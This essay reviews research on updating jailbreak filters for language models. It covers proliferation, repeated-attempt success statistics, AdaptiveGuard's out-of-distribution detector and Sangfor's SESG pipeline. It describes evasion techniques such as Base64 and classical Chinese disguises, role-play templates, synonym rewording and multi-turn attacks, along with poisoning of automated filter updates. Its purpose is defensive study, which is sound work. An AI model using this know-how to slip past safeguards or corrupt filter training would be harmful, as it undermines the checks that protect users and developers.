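The best later evidence comes from Anthropic, which tried proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from the human red-teaming of its prototype classifiers. It divided the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a more realistic test than the benchmark because people wrote the attacks and the classifier had to handle later ones. But both halves came from the same exercise, so many of the later prompts may have been refinements of earlier ones. The participants also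 wrote all the prompts against the prototypes and had no chance to adapt to the new classifier.

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method with newer models. When they trained the classifier normally, it wrongly flagged between 0.8% and 3.2% of the harmless queries in each of four collections. Even the lower figure is 16 times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's final 2026 design refused. The comparison is rough because the data differ, but a system that works in a benchmark may still be too disruptive for a large service.

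Other researchers have tried to make the updates more automatic. *Rapid Response* assumes that someone or something labels successful attacks, and paying people to label them is expensive. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) instead proposes detectors that retrain on their own labels. The risk is that a detector would also train on the labels it got wrong. The paper's benchmark has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats unfamiliar prompts as a sign that the filter needs updating.

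Developers can also prepare before real attacks appear. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a filter against an automated attacker that also keeps evolving. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks. This preparation is useful, but it covers only strategies the automated attacker finds, so it can't replace watching for attacks that people invent.

Rewording an attack to avoid detection can also weaken it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares new prompts with a store of known attacks. In one test, a language model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms, over up to 20 rounds, to make them less similar to the stored attacks. Only 1.4% of the reworded attacks succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the originals. Anthropic similarly found that its red-teamers often spoiled their own questions by rewording them. The test was fairly gentle,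 though, because the model reworded the attacks only to reduce their similarity, while a capable attacker would also check that each new version still worked.

### How long 1.3% would hold

An attack success rate of 1.3% is low for one attempt, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.013, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% at 53 attempts. At the 12% success rate without proliferation, it would take only six. Proliferation therefore means about nine times as many attempts, which is a modest obstacle for an attacker who sends prompts automatically.

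Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the developer. An attacker can learn from each refusal, concentrate on the family that works best and reuse a prompt once it succeeds. But resending a blocked prompt achieves little, because the filter will probably block it again. The developer can also suspend an account after a run of blocked prompts, or update the filter before the attacker reaches attempt 53.

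Some requests are also much harder to unblock than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attacks using 159 harmful requests. The formula above worked well for any one request but not for the average over all requests, because a few very difficult ones stayed blocked for a long time.

To see why, suppose that out of every ten requests, one has a 13% chance of being unblocked on each attempt and the other nine have none. The average success rate is still 1.3%. After 53 attempts at each request, the attacker would almost certainly have unblocked the vulnerable one, but the overall share unblocked would be about 10%, not 50%. How serious that is depends on which request is vulnerable.

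Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to forecast what persistent attackers will achieve. They assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests still blocked is approximately

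C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A smaller α means that more of the requests are very hard to unblock, so success rises more slowly. If α is 0.4 and the average success rate for one attempt is 1.3%, the full version of the model gives about 140 attempts, not 53, before half the requests have been unblocked. Once N is large, each further doubling unblocks about a quarter of those that remain.

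Developers should directly measure how often an attack succeeds over repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer that compared only first attempts might prioritize the wrong attack. Testing doesn't have to be exhaustive, since the researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error below 2 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points.

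Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a patched filter fails once in 10,000 attacks, a test with 1,000 attacks has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million attacks would produce about 100. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) anticipates such failures by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then using the highest of these probabilities to predict what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries.

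### When a fast patch is enough

Fast patching works only if the developer can recognise successful attacks afterwards. The benchmark treats another language model's judgement of each answer as correct, but in practice an attack that disguises the answer may also evade the monitor. Bounties can supply some examples, but if an attacker keeps a jailbreak private, the developer has no example from which to generate variants. Peng and colleagues therefore expect monitoring to work best when most people who discover jailbreaks are well-intentioned and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers.

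The patch must also arrive in time. In 2025, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That would repeatedly interrupt anyone who needed steady help for months, but a person with only an afternoon's work could wait for the next jailbreak.

Full automation would shorten these openings but also let attackers interfere. Huang and colleagues showed that attackers who get their own jailbreaks into the process can corrupt the generated examples, so that the retrained classifier blocks harmless prompts or misses harmful ones. Redwood Research had warned about this kind of data poisoning and proposed that a person approve each update before it goes live. That check seems worth a short delay, since deploying a retrained classifier can take days anyway.

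The hardest condition to meet is that no single failure does grave harm. Fast patching suits misuse whose damage builds up gradually. Redwood Research, for example, estimated that keeping cybercrime damage below $100 million might require limiting a model to 100,000 answers to criminal queries, which would give the developer time to notice and respond. The estimate assumed that models would mainly lower the cost of existing hackers' work, so it would not apply to a model that could carry out a major attack in one session. Peng and colleagues add that a developer may get some warning if people first use a jailbreak for minor mischief, such as making the model swear.

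For biological and chemical weapons, the argument depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic assumed dozens of queries over weeks or months, but acknowledged that its case was weaker for short interactions, since a non-expert might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. Redwood Research also thought that a threat needing only 1 to 30 queries was unlikely, but that this possibility could be decisive for the argument. If ten queries were enough, the monitor in Redwood's example would catch the attacker only 40% of the time.

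Anthropic was also somewhat reassured by its finding that most jailbreaks made the model's answers worse, which would limit the damage before a patch. That may be less true of newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and reached the opposite conclusion. If attackers can get full-quality answers, each day before a patch is more dangerous than Anthropic assumed in 2025, and the case for restricting access until the patch is ready is stronger.

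## Detecting unfamiliar prompts automatically: AdaptiveGuard

RapidResponseBench supplied examples of new attacks, but in live traffic a developer has to find them. *AdaptiveGuard* describes a filter that looks for them by automatically flagging out-of-distribution prompts, meaning prompts unlike its training data. Two Australian universities developed the filter with Transurban, a toll road operator.

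### A toll operator's assistant

Transurban's Australian tolling brand, Linkt, used to have a customer assistant that gave fixed replies to menu choices, so there was nothing to jailbreak. The new assistant uses a language model that looks up Linkt's support documents and writes its own answers. Customers can now type anything, including a request for help dodging tolls.

Transurban put a rule-based filter in front of the model. *RAGVA* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports on several days of discussion with nine of the company's engineers, which identified a need for filters that adapt to new threats. At that stage, the concern about fixed filters was not backed by a count of attacks they had missed.

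Researchers later measured this by testing LlamaGuard-8B, a version of Meta's Llama Guard. They disguised each of 100 unsafe plain-English prompts in three ways. The filter caught 72% of the originals, 50% when a template of instructions surrounded the request, 20% when program code did, and 12% when the request was in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

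The Base64 result, which looks the worst, is the easiest to fix because software can decode the text before the filter reads it. In a test of another filter, *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that the filter caught 7% of Base64 prompts without decoding and all 100 with decoding. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combined decoding and translation with light retraining of Llama Guard. Decoding and translation alone raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 58% to about 76%, while retraining alone raised it to 92%. Decoders also can't catch the unanticipated disguises that AdaptiveGuard is meant to catch, because they work only for codes that a developer has anticipated.

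### Measuring how unusual a prompt is

AdaptiveGuard classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe and separately checks whether it is unfamiliar. It does both with GPT-2, a small, old language model, which the researchers fine-tuned on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. These came from a dataset that Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues describe in *AEGIS2.0* (2025). The researchers kept only prompts of under 100 characters, to match the typical length of Transurban's customer queries.

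To check a prompt, the system first converts it into a vector, or list of numbers, by averaging the activations for its tokens in GPT-2's second-to-last layer. It then compares this vector with the average for the known safe prompts and the average for the known unsafe ones. The distance to each group is

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

where f(x) is the prompt's vector and μ_c is the average vector of group c, either safe or unsafe. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among the known prompts and which numbers tend to vary together.

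This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a prompt lies from a group's average relative to how much known prompts normally vary. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, which varied independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A prompt 10 above average on the first number would be at a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. A prompt 5 above average on the second would be at a distance of 5, which is very unusual, even though its straight-line distance from the average is smaller. If the two numbers normally rose together, a prompt with one above average and the other below would also count as distant.

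AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold. In the best-performing version, the researchers set the threshold so that 99% of the training prompts fell below it. A plainly worded unsafe prompt should not be flagged, because it lies close to the known unsafe ones, so the classifier has to block it.

The researchers also trained the model to separate ordinary prompts from 17,176 jailbreaks taken from the dataset in Luo, Liu and colleagues' *JailBreakV* (2024).

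A flag triggers an update by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones. For one of GPT-2's 768-by-768 weight matrices, the researchers' settings would require training about 49,000 numbers instead of 590,000. Changing fewer numbers makes the update less likely to erase what the model learned earlier. The flag doesn't block the prompt, so if the classifier labels a new jailbreak safe, the assistant still receives it, and the update helps only against later attempts.

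### Detection and updating in the tests

The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks from ten families and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks (its recall), and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks (its precision). The researchers also report that it detected 992 jailbreaks, which would be a recall of 94.5%. Mahalanobis distance did better than three other ways of detecting unfamiliar prompts. The researchers compared three thresholds on the same test data and reported the best, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

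For the update test, they started with a fresh copy of the filter for each jailbreak family, trained it on one detected jailbreak at a time, and tested it after each step on 50 others from the same family. AdaptiveGuard reached its best performance after a median of two steps, against four for LlamaGuard. The number of steps ranged from 2 to 38 for AdaptiveGuard and from 4 to 44 for LlamaGuard. Role-play templates took few steps to learn, while Base64 and translation into Zulu took more.

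The saving in computing time hardly matters, since a step took 0.6 seconds for AdaptiveGuard and about 2 seconds for LlamaGuard-8B. Needing two examples instead of four is more useful when few people have tried a new attack. But AdaptiveGuard had an advantage because it had already been trained on known jailbreaks. That training dataset drew on 78 public templates. *SHIELD* (2024) describes what appears to be the same set and says it includes the "Do Anything Now" family, one of the ten in the test. So some of the supposedly new attacks were probably familiar to AdaptiveGuard.

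The researchers also checked whether the updates damaged performance on the 954 ordinary prompts. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score of 85% after the updates, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard-8B. AdaptiveGuard's score changed by no more than 0.4 points during updating, which is good evidence that LoRA preserved what the filter had learned.

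The F1 score is less impressive than it looks, because 640 of the 954 prompts were unsafe. If F1 measures how well the filter finds unsafe prompts, a filter that blocked everything would have a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 80%. When the researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights instead of using LoRA, the filter caught every jailbreak and scored 80% on ordinary prompts, which is about what one would expect if it had learned to block nearly everything. A developer would need to know how many of the 314 safe prompts each version blocked, which can't be calculated from the F1 score alone.

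In a further test, the researchers trained one copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten families in sequence, and it caught every held-out jailbreak. However, they tested it on each family just after training it on that family, so the result is little evidence of whether it could still catch jailbreaks from earlier families.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Just over half of the prompts in the detection test were attacks, a far higher share than a customer service assistant would normally receive. The reported precision implies about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If a share π of real traffic consists of attacks, precision becomes

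r·π / [r·π + f·(1 − π)]

where r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate. The table applies the test's rates to 100,000 prompts.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Attacks flagged | Other prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 955 | about 3,420 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 96 | about 3,460 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | about 3,460 | 0.03% |

At one attack per 1,000 prompts, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% before half of the flags were attacks.

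The real false alarm rate could easily be higher than 3.5%. The ordinary test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so few would have looked unfamiliar. The test included no group of harmless but unusual prompts, such as a question in Zulu or a long invoice pasted in by a customer. A detector trained on general chat might flag even a routine question about tolls, so Transurban would need to recalibrate it on Linkt's traffic.

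*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found this weakness in similar detectors for models that accept images. A Mahalanobis detector trained only on harmless inputs did almost perfectly on an existing benchmark, but the paper warns that such detectors tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for malicious ones. It proposes scoring each input by its distance to the nearest harmless group minus its distance to the nearest malicious group. An input at a distance of 12 from harmless examples and 11 from malicious ones would score only 1, because it is unlike either group. An input at distances of 9 and 2 would score 7, which is much more suspicious. But the developer needs malicious examples to measure against, and a new kind of attack may be equally far from both groups and so receive a low score.

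### Who labels a flagged prompt

Distance shows that a prompt is unusual, but the filter needs a label to learn from the prompt. In the experiments, the researchers had labels because they made every jailbreak from a prompt already marked unsafe. They updated the filter using only correctly detected jailbreaks, so the 33 or so false alarms never entered the training data.

In AdaptiveGuard's design, no human reviews flagged prompts before the system updates on them. If a live system labelled every flagged prompt unsafe, and one in 1,000 prompts was an attack, it would train on about 36 ordinary prompts for each attack. It would gradually learn to block customers who write in unusual ways. An attacker could make this worse by deliberately sending strange but harmless prompts, a form of the data poisoning that Huang and colleagues demonstrated against rapid response.

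A person or a second model therefore has to decide which flagged prompts are harmful. A small service could manage this, since 10,000 prompts a day would produce about 350 flags, and reviewers could save time by grouping similar prompts. Their labels would still contain errors. For the dataset behind AdaptiveGuard, Ghosh and colleagues used 12 annotators and collected at least three labels for each item, but agreement was only about 74%. Review would also take much longer than updating the filter, so how quickly the filter adapts depends mostly on how long it takes to label a few examples.

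### Harmful requests that look normal

A more basic problem is that a harmful request in ordinary words may not look unusual. A driver who wants to avoid tolls and a customer with a muddy car might both ask what happens when a camera can't read a number plate. The prompt would be close to known safe prompts, so the detector wouldn't flag it and the filter wouldn't update.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, on fluent jailbreaks from public sources. The filter flagged none in 3,000 test records. This evidence is limited because the collection contained only 100 prompts and the researchers defined these attacks partly by their normal perplexity. The result shows that jailbreaks without odd wording circulate publicly, but it doesn't show that a detector based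 on distance would miss them, since two equally fluent texts can have very different vectors if they mean different things.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful prompts do stand out if a detector compares their meaning with that of safe prompts alone. They measured how far 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones were from the average safe text, using Mahalanobis distance. A randomly chosen toxic text was farther away than a randomly chosen safe one 94.4% of the time. But toxic text and everyday requests often differ in subject and tone, so they are much easier to tell apart than the two drivers' questions about number plates. AdaptiveGuard also measures distance from known unsafe prompts, so it would treat many plainly harmful requests as familiar even if they were far from the safe ones.

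AdaptiveGuard's own test only partly answers the objection. Several of the ten families, including "Do Anything Now" and a method based on nested fiction, use readable English. The detector missed at most 58 jailbreaks in total and each family had 105, so it must have flagged at least 47 from every family, including those in readable English.

These attacks still wrapped the harmful request in conspicuous text. Popular jailbreak templates are 400 to 1,000 tokens long, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), whereas AdaptiveGuard's training prompts had under 100 characters. Length alone could have made many of the attacks look unusual. None of the ten families was a short question reworded to seem innocent, although rewording was one of the most successful strategies against Anthropic's prototype. The test also left out attacks spread over several harmless-looking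 messages, which Pratap and colleagues found hard to detect. Even a monitor that accumulated evidence over a whole conversation missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

The objection therefore still applies to the attacks that are hardest to block. AdaptiveGuard can find new disguises if someone checks its flags, but it cannot learn from a harmful prompt that looks familiar and that its classifier labels safe. Such errors may be common, since LlamaGuard-8B missed 28% of undisguised unsafe prompts. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged prompts would uncover few of these errors, because if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 prompts to find one. Checking the assistant's answers as well, as Anthropic's classifiers do, is more promising.

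## Replacing a manual update cycle: Sangfor's filter, 2026

When a filter can't detect a harmful prompt written in ordinary words, it can still be updated with information from people. Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, sells a filter that checks the prompts and answers of other companies' language models. Its staff used to update the filter entirely by hand, but in 2026 the company automated most of the work that follows the discovery of a threat. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), and compares it with the manual process.

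### The manual cycle

Under the old process, Sangfor's blue team (the staff who defend against attacks) discovered a new threat and analysts triaged it. Annotators then labelled new examples by hand, and engineers retrained the filter, inspected its mistakes and redeployed it. They usually had to repeat the labelling and retraining several times. Each threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team could handle only three or four a month.

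Sangfor's filter has to deal with two kinds of threat. One is a new jailbreak technique, such as rewriting a familiar harmful request in classical Chinese. The other is a harmful category missing from the training data, such as gambling advice phrased as neutral analysis. The second kind need not involve a jailbreak, because the user may not have disguised anything, but the filter still misses the request.

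Sangfor defines harm according to the content rules where its customers operate. Its ten categories include terrorism and cybercrime, but also subversion of state power and damage to the country's reputation. One of the new threats was a false claim about which country a territory belongs to, placed in a question about another topic, such as local food. Many developers elsewhere would not block such a question. The update method would work with other rules, but comparisons between Sangfor's filter and other companies' filters depend partly on what each company counts as harmful.

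### How a threat reaches the system

People still find new jailbreak techniques. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable because the techniques vary so much. The blue team instead collects them from customer feedback, internal red-teaming, preprints and security forums. For each technique, the team writes a description and supplies at least 30 examples.

The description has to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones on the same topic. For gambling, a text counts as harmful if it helps or encourages someone to gamble, but not if it only discusses gambling or warns against it. The rest of the system relies on this distinction, so drawing it badly would produce thousands of mislabelled examples.

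Sangfor learns of new harmful categories mainly from its customers. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank reporting that the filter let through requests for gambling help. A bank may have to answer for what its chatbot says, so Sangfor's business customers send it reports of missed harm that the developer of a consumer chatbot would rarely receive. These reports are still a biased sample, because customers are more likely to notice harm that could embarrass them or get them into trouble than harm to strangers.

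To find categories that no customer has reported, Sangfor gives each conversation a novelty score. A separate model converts the conversation into a vector, and the system finds the ten training examples with the most similar vectors. The score is the average cosine distance to those ten:

s(x) = (1/10) · Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

where φ(x) is the conversation's vector and the sum runs over the ten nearest training examples x′. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the ten nearest examples all had a cosine of 0.9 with a conversation, its score would be 0.1. If their cosines were all 0.6, the score would be 0.4, and the conversation would be much less like anything in the training data.

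Sangfor sets the threshold by scoring each training example against the others and taking the 99th percentile. Even if nothing had changed, about 1% of traffic would exceed it, or 10,000 conversations a day on a service that handles a million. The system therefore groups similar conversations and sends the blue team only groups of at least 30. The team decides whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

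The 30-member rule saves reviewers a lot of work but delays the discovery of rare threats. Suppose one request in 100,000 belongs to a new harmful category. A service with a million requests a day would receive 30 of them in three days, while one with 10,000 a day would need 300 days. The delay would be longer if the score missed some of these requests or the system put them in different groups.

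AdaptiveGuard compares a prompt with the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one, whereas the novelty score compares it with individual examples. This should help with a topic that lies close to an average but is unlike anything the filter was trained on. It wouldn't help much with the driver who asks what happens when a camera can't read a number plate, because the training data would probably contain similar harmless questions. Ming and colleagues don't report how many new categories the score found before a customer did.

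### From 30 examples to a new filter

Once the blue team confirms a threat, SESG generates about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, a language model works out rules for rewriting a request in that style. It then applies the rules to plainly worded requests from a pool of over 100,000 that the blue team had already labelled. Each rewritten request keeps its original label.

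In the homework example, the system might learn to turn a request into a play. It would then rewrite both requests for finished answers, which the filter should block, and requests for hints, which the filter should allow. A filter trained on both can't do well by blocking every play. Proliferation, as Peng and colleagues first proposed it, generated variants only of the attacks.

For a new harmful category, the system generates additional harmful requests and pairs them with harmless ones on the same topic. For example, it might pair a request for a betting strategy with a request for ways to discourage gambling. If the harmless examples were unrelated, the filter could learn to block anything that mentions gambling.

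SESG uses three language models to write the examples, partly for variety and partly because a single model refuses some of the requests. It then checks that each example has the right format and that its label agrees with the blue team's boundary. For a jailbreak technique, it also checks that the examples cover all ten categories of harm. Examples that fail go back for repair.

To select examples, the system next has the current filter label each one eight times. An example counts as hard if the filter gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. The system keeps every hard example and adds some easy ones, equal in number to 25% of the hard examples on the side where the filter does worse and 50% on the side where it does better.

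For gambling, the filter's main problem was letting harmful requests through. The published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. SESG would add 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, making 2,740 in all. These additions would raise the harmless share of the training set from 27% to 31%, a small change that turned out to matter.

Finally, SESG retrains the filter, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the new examples and those kept from earlier rounds. It starts from the same base model each time, so a failed round leaves nothing behind. What happens next depends on the new filter's F1 score (precision and recall combined):

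- If the score on the new threat is below 90%, the system generates new examples.
- If it is at least 95%, and no score on an earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points, the new filter can go into service.
- Otherwise, the system tries a second stage of training. The filter gives several verdicts on each example, and the training rewards correct ones and penalises missed harm more than wrongly blocked harmless prompts.

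After a second failure, SESG hands the threat to the blue team.

### Elapsed time and staff time

The automated round takes 16 to 24 hours from when the blue team starts to confirm the threat. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming it and preparing the examples. Generation takes about 5 hours, validation 3 and retraining 6, using eight high-end graphics processors. The second stage of training, which two of the six published rounds needed, adds about 8 hours.

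| Measure | Manual cycle | SESG |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time per threat | a few days to two weeks | 16 to 24 hours |
| Staff time per threat | 40 to 90 hours | about 2 hours |
| Threats handled | 3 or 4 a month | 14 in two months |

The saving in staff time is less certain than the table suggests. In their summary, Ming and colleagues compare the 40 to 90 hours with the 2 hours of human effort, but they later plot the same range as elapsed time. Ninety hours of elapsed time is less than four days, yet the cycle could take two weeks. At eight hours a day, 40 to 90 hours is 5 to 11 working days, which fits much better. The range is therefore probably working time, though some of that may have been spent waiting for the filter to train.

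If the 40 to 90 hours are staff time, SESG reduces that time by a factor of 20 to 45. If they are elapsed time, an automated round is roughly two to six times as fast. Either saving would be worthwhile, but only the first would mean Sangfor had removed nearly all the labour from an update.

Neither comparison covers the whole response. The automated time is measured from when an attack is confirmed, so it excludes the time the attack circulates before anyone notices it. It also excludes a release review that Ming and colleagues mention without saying who does it or how long it takes. The manual estimate of up to two weeks includes discovery and triage, so comparing it with the 16 to 24 hours exaggerates the difference.

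Much of the saving probably comes from generating the training data instead of labelling it by hand. Anthropic had already retrained a classifier quickly this way. A fairer test of SESG's other parts would compare SESG with engineers who also used generated data. Ming and colleagues don't make that comparison or explain how they timed the manual work.

Some updates need no retraining. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses for its customer-facing assistants. A language model compares each message with a written list of what the assistant may do. The researchers studied which messages the filter wrongly allowed or blocked, then reworded the list. On their own benchmark, the share of unwanted messages that the filter allowed fell from 9.9% to 4.7%, while it still blocked only about 3.7% of legitimate ones. Adding a list of forbidden requests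 raised the share of legitimate messages blocked to 8.2%. A list of permitted tasks is practical for an assistant with a narrow job, but nobody could write one for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Accuracy on the six published threats

Sangfor needed to add protection against 15 threats between April and June 2026, and SESG did so for 14. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, so SESG failed twice and the blue team took over. At the old rate of three or four threats a month, the team would have handled six to eight in two months.

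Ming and colleagues published detailed results for six of the 15. The first version in the table is the filter Sangfor was using on 30 March 2026, before any automated updates.

| Threat | First version (F1) | After its own round (F1) | Final version (F1) | Test prompts, harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 1,039 / 898 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 2,034 / 1,795 |
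| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 128 / 56 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 357 / 399 |
| Role play | 84.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 1,260 / 643 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 413 / 497 |

Each update fixed the problem it was meant to fix, and later updates hardly affected the earlier gains. The researchers also ran all six rounds on three other base models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and got similar improvements, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particular base model.

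The final version also beat eight filters from other developers on all six threats. The comparison favored Sangfor's filter, because the others had not been trained on Sangfor's examples and Ming and colleagues chose threats that existing filters struggled with. None of the eight scored above 28% on false territorial claims, but their developers may not have designed them to block such claims. On classical Chinese, where the harmful content was more familiar, the best of the eight scored 93.4%.

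AdaptiveGuard did much worse than SESG on both kinds of misinformation because its detector never flagged either as unusual. This supports the objection that AdaptiveGuard can't learn from harmful prompts that look ordinary.

The researchers also tested the filter on three sets of published attacks, to check that it had not just learned the style of Sangfor's own traffic. The final version's F1 scores were 94.0% on classical Chinese, 97.1% on role play and 92.4% on logical notation. These sets contained no harmless prompts that the filter could wrongly block, so F1 overstates the share of attacks it caught. That share is F1 / (2 − F1), or about 89%, 94% and 86%, which means the filter missed about one in seven of the attacks in logical notation.

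None of these tests measured what happened after release. Attackers could have studied the updated filter and changed their methods, and Ming and colleagues don't report how often each threat got through in later traffic. When they say SESG "closed" a threat, they mean the new filter met its targets and went into service.

### False positives

There is no sign that the updates blocked more harmless prompts, but the evidence is limited because Ming and colleagues give false positive rates for only two of the six threats. The rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5% for gambling (from about 71 of the 399 harmless test prompts to 6) and from 66.9% to 1.7% for role play (from about 430 of 643 to 11).

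The first version already caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts, so that update mainly helped by unblocking harmless ones. The first version had blocked many harmless role-play prompts, which was not obvious from its F1 score of 84%.

The drop in false positives may be exaggerated. The researchers say they built the test sets from harmful prompts the filter had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly blocked. Testing a filter on its own past mistakes makes it look worse than it would on typical traffic. But not every test prompt can be a past mistake, since the first version handled most of the harmful role-play prompts correctly.

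For the other threats, the F1 scores give only an upper limit on the false positive rate. The filter could have reached its final score on classical Chinese while blocking as many as 81 of the 898 harmless prompts, or 9%, if it caught every harmful one. Classical Chinese is a normal subject of study, so a developer would want to know the actual rate.

Ming and colleagues report no false positive rate on ordinary customer traffic, which would be the best test of whether the updates made the filter too strict. They report that its F1 scores on six public benchmarks were about the same or slightly better after the updates. On XSTest, which tests for excessive caution, the score rose from 79.7% to 82.7%, though several rival filters did better. SESG's release rule uses F1 scores on the new and earlier threats and has no separate limit on false positives, so it might approve a filter that had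 become too strict about something else.

The researchers also tested different mixes of training examples. When they trained on only the hard gambling examples, the new filter caught 90% of harmful prompts instead of 99% and wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless ones. When they added easy examples in the reverse proportions, it still wrongly blocked 8.0%. A developer that retrains a filter only on its mistakes could therefore overcorrect, much as complaint-driven tuning can.

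Using all 4,000 examples worked about as well as using SESG's selection. The F1 score for gambling was 97.3% with all the examples and 98.6% with the selection, and the two scores for role play were almost identical. The selection mainly saves training time, and the saving grows with each round because later rounds train on the earlier examples again. Ming and colleagues report that training on only the hard examples lowered F1 for role play by 9 points, but their detection and false positive rates imply a drop of about 5, so that result looks like an error.

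In the role-play round, the second stage of training raised the filter's score on role play from 93.5% to 98.4% and improved its scores on all the earlier attack types. But its score on mathematical notation, which it had not yet been trained to handle, fell from 73.2% to 68.7%. This suggests that training a filter against known attacks can make it slightly worse against attacks it hasn't been trained on.

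### The work that stayed manual

Sangfor's staff still find new jailbreak techniques, decide what counts as harmful, confirm each threat and take over when automation fails. They also built the pool of labelled requests that SESG depends on. A company without one would need much more than 2 hours of staff time for its first update. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover attacks spread over a conversation.

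Ming and colleagues deliberately keep human confirmation because it makes the training data harder for attackers to poison. This seems sensible, since the human work takes only 2 hours. If a round lasts at least 16 hours, removing that work would shorten it by at most an eighth.

The comparison with manual work comes only from Sangfor, and three of the eight researchers were employees there or did the work as interns. Nobody outside the project seems to have replicated the comparison. The team released its nine test sets, which let others check how well filters handle these threats, but not verify the staff hours or the 14 successful updates. The large improvements on the six published threats are fairly convincing, but the exact labour saving is much less so.

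Other researchers have tried to automate labelling entirely. *JailbreaksOverTime* compares a detector updated every week with human labels to one that retrains on its own labels. When both started with a month of human labels, each caught 99.7% of later jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for a detector that was never updated. The weekly human labels mattered more when the starting set covered only a week. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector that received them caught 99.8% of jailbreaks, and the self-trained one caught 97.3%.

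Self-training probably did well because the attacks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the benchmark's 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled repeatedly and combined with different harmful requests. Against two kinds of automated attack missing from the training data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts.

*GuardrailAgent* describes an attempt to automate the discovery stage that Sangfor leaves to people. The system searches regularly for new papers and datasets about jailbreaks, summarises the techniques and adds them to its store of known attacks. It also checks the model's answers and, if it finds an attack that the prompt check missed, stores the prompt for future checks.

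This second route worked well in one test. Starting with an empty store, the system went from catching 3% of attacks to catching 80% after about 90 harmful prompts. But in another test on jailbreaks known to have worked, the answer check caught only 16% of those that had passed the prompt check, and the system could learn nothing from the rest. The system was also weaker against attacks that another model kept refining, since these varied more in meaning.

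The filter's delays and false alarms would be hard to accept in a live service. The prompt check took an average of 6.8 seconds and the answer check another 3.6. The filter wrongly blocked 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. The tests also used three old models with weak safeguards, so it is unclear how much protection the filter would add to current models.

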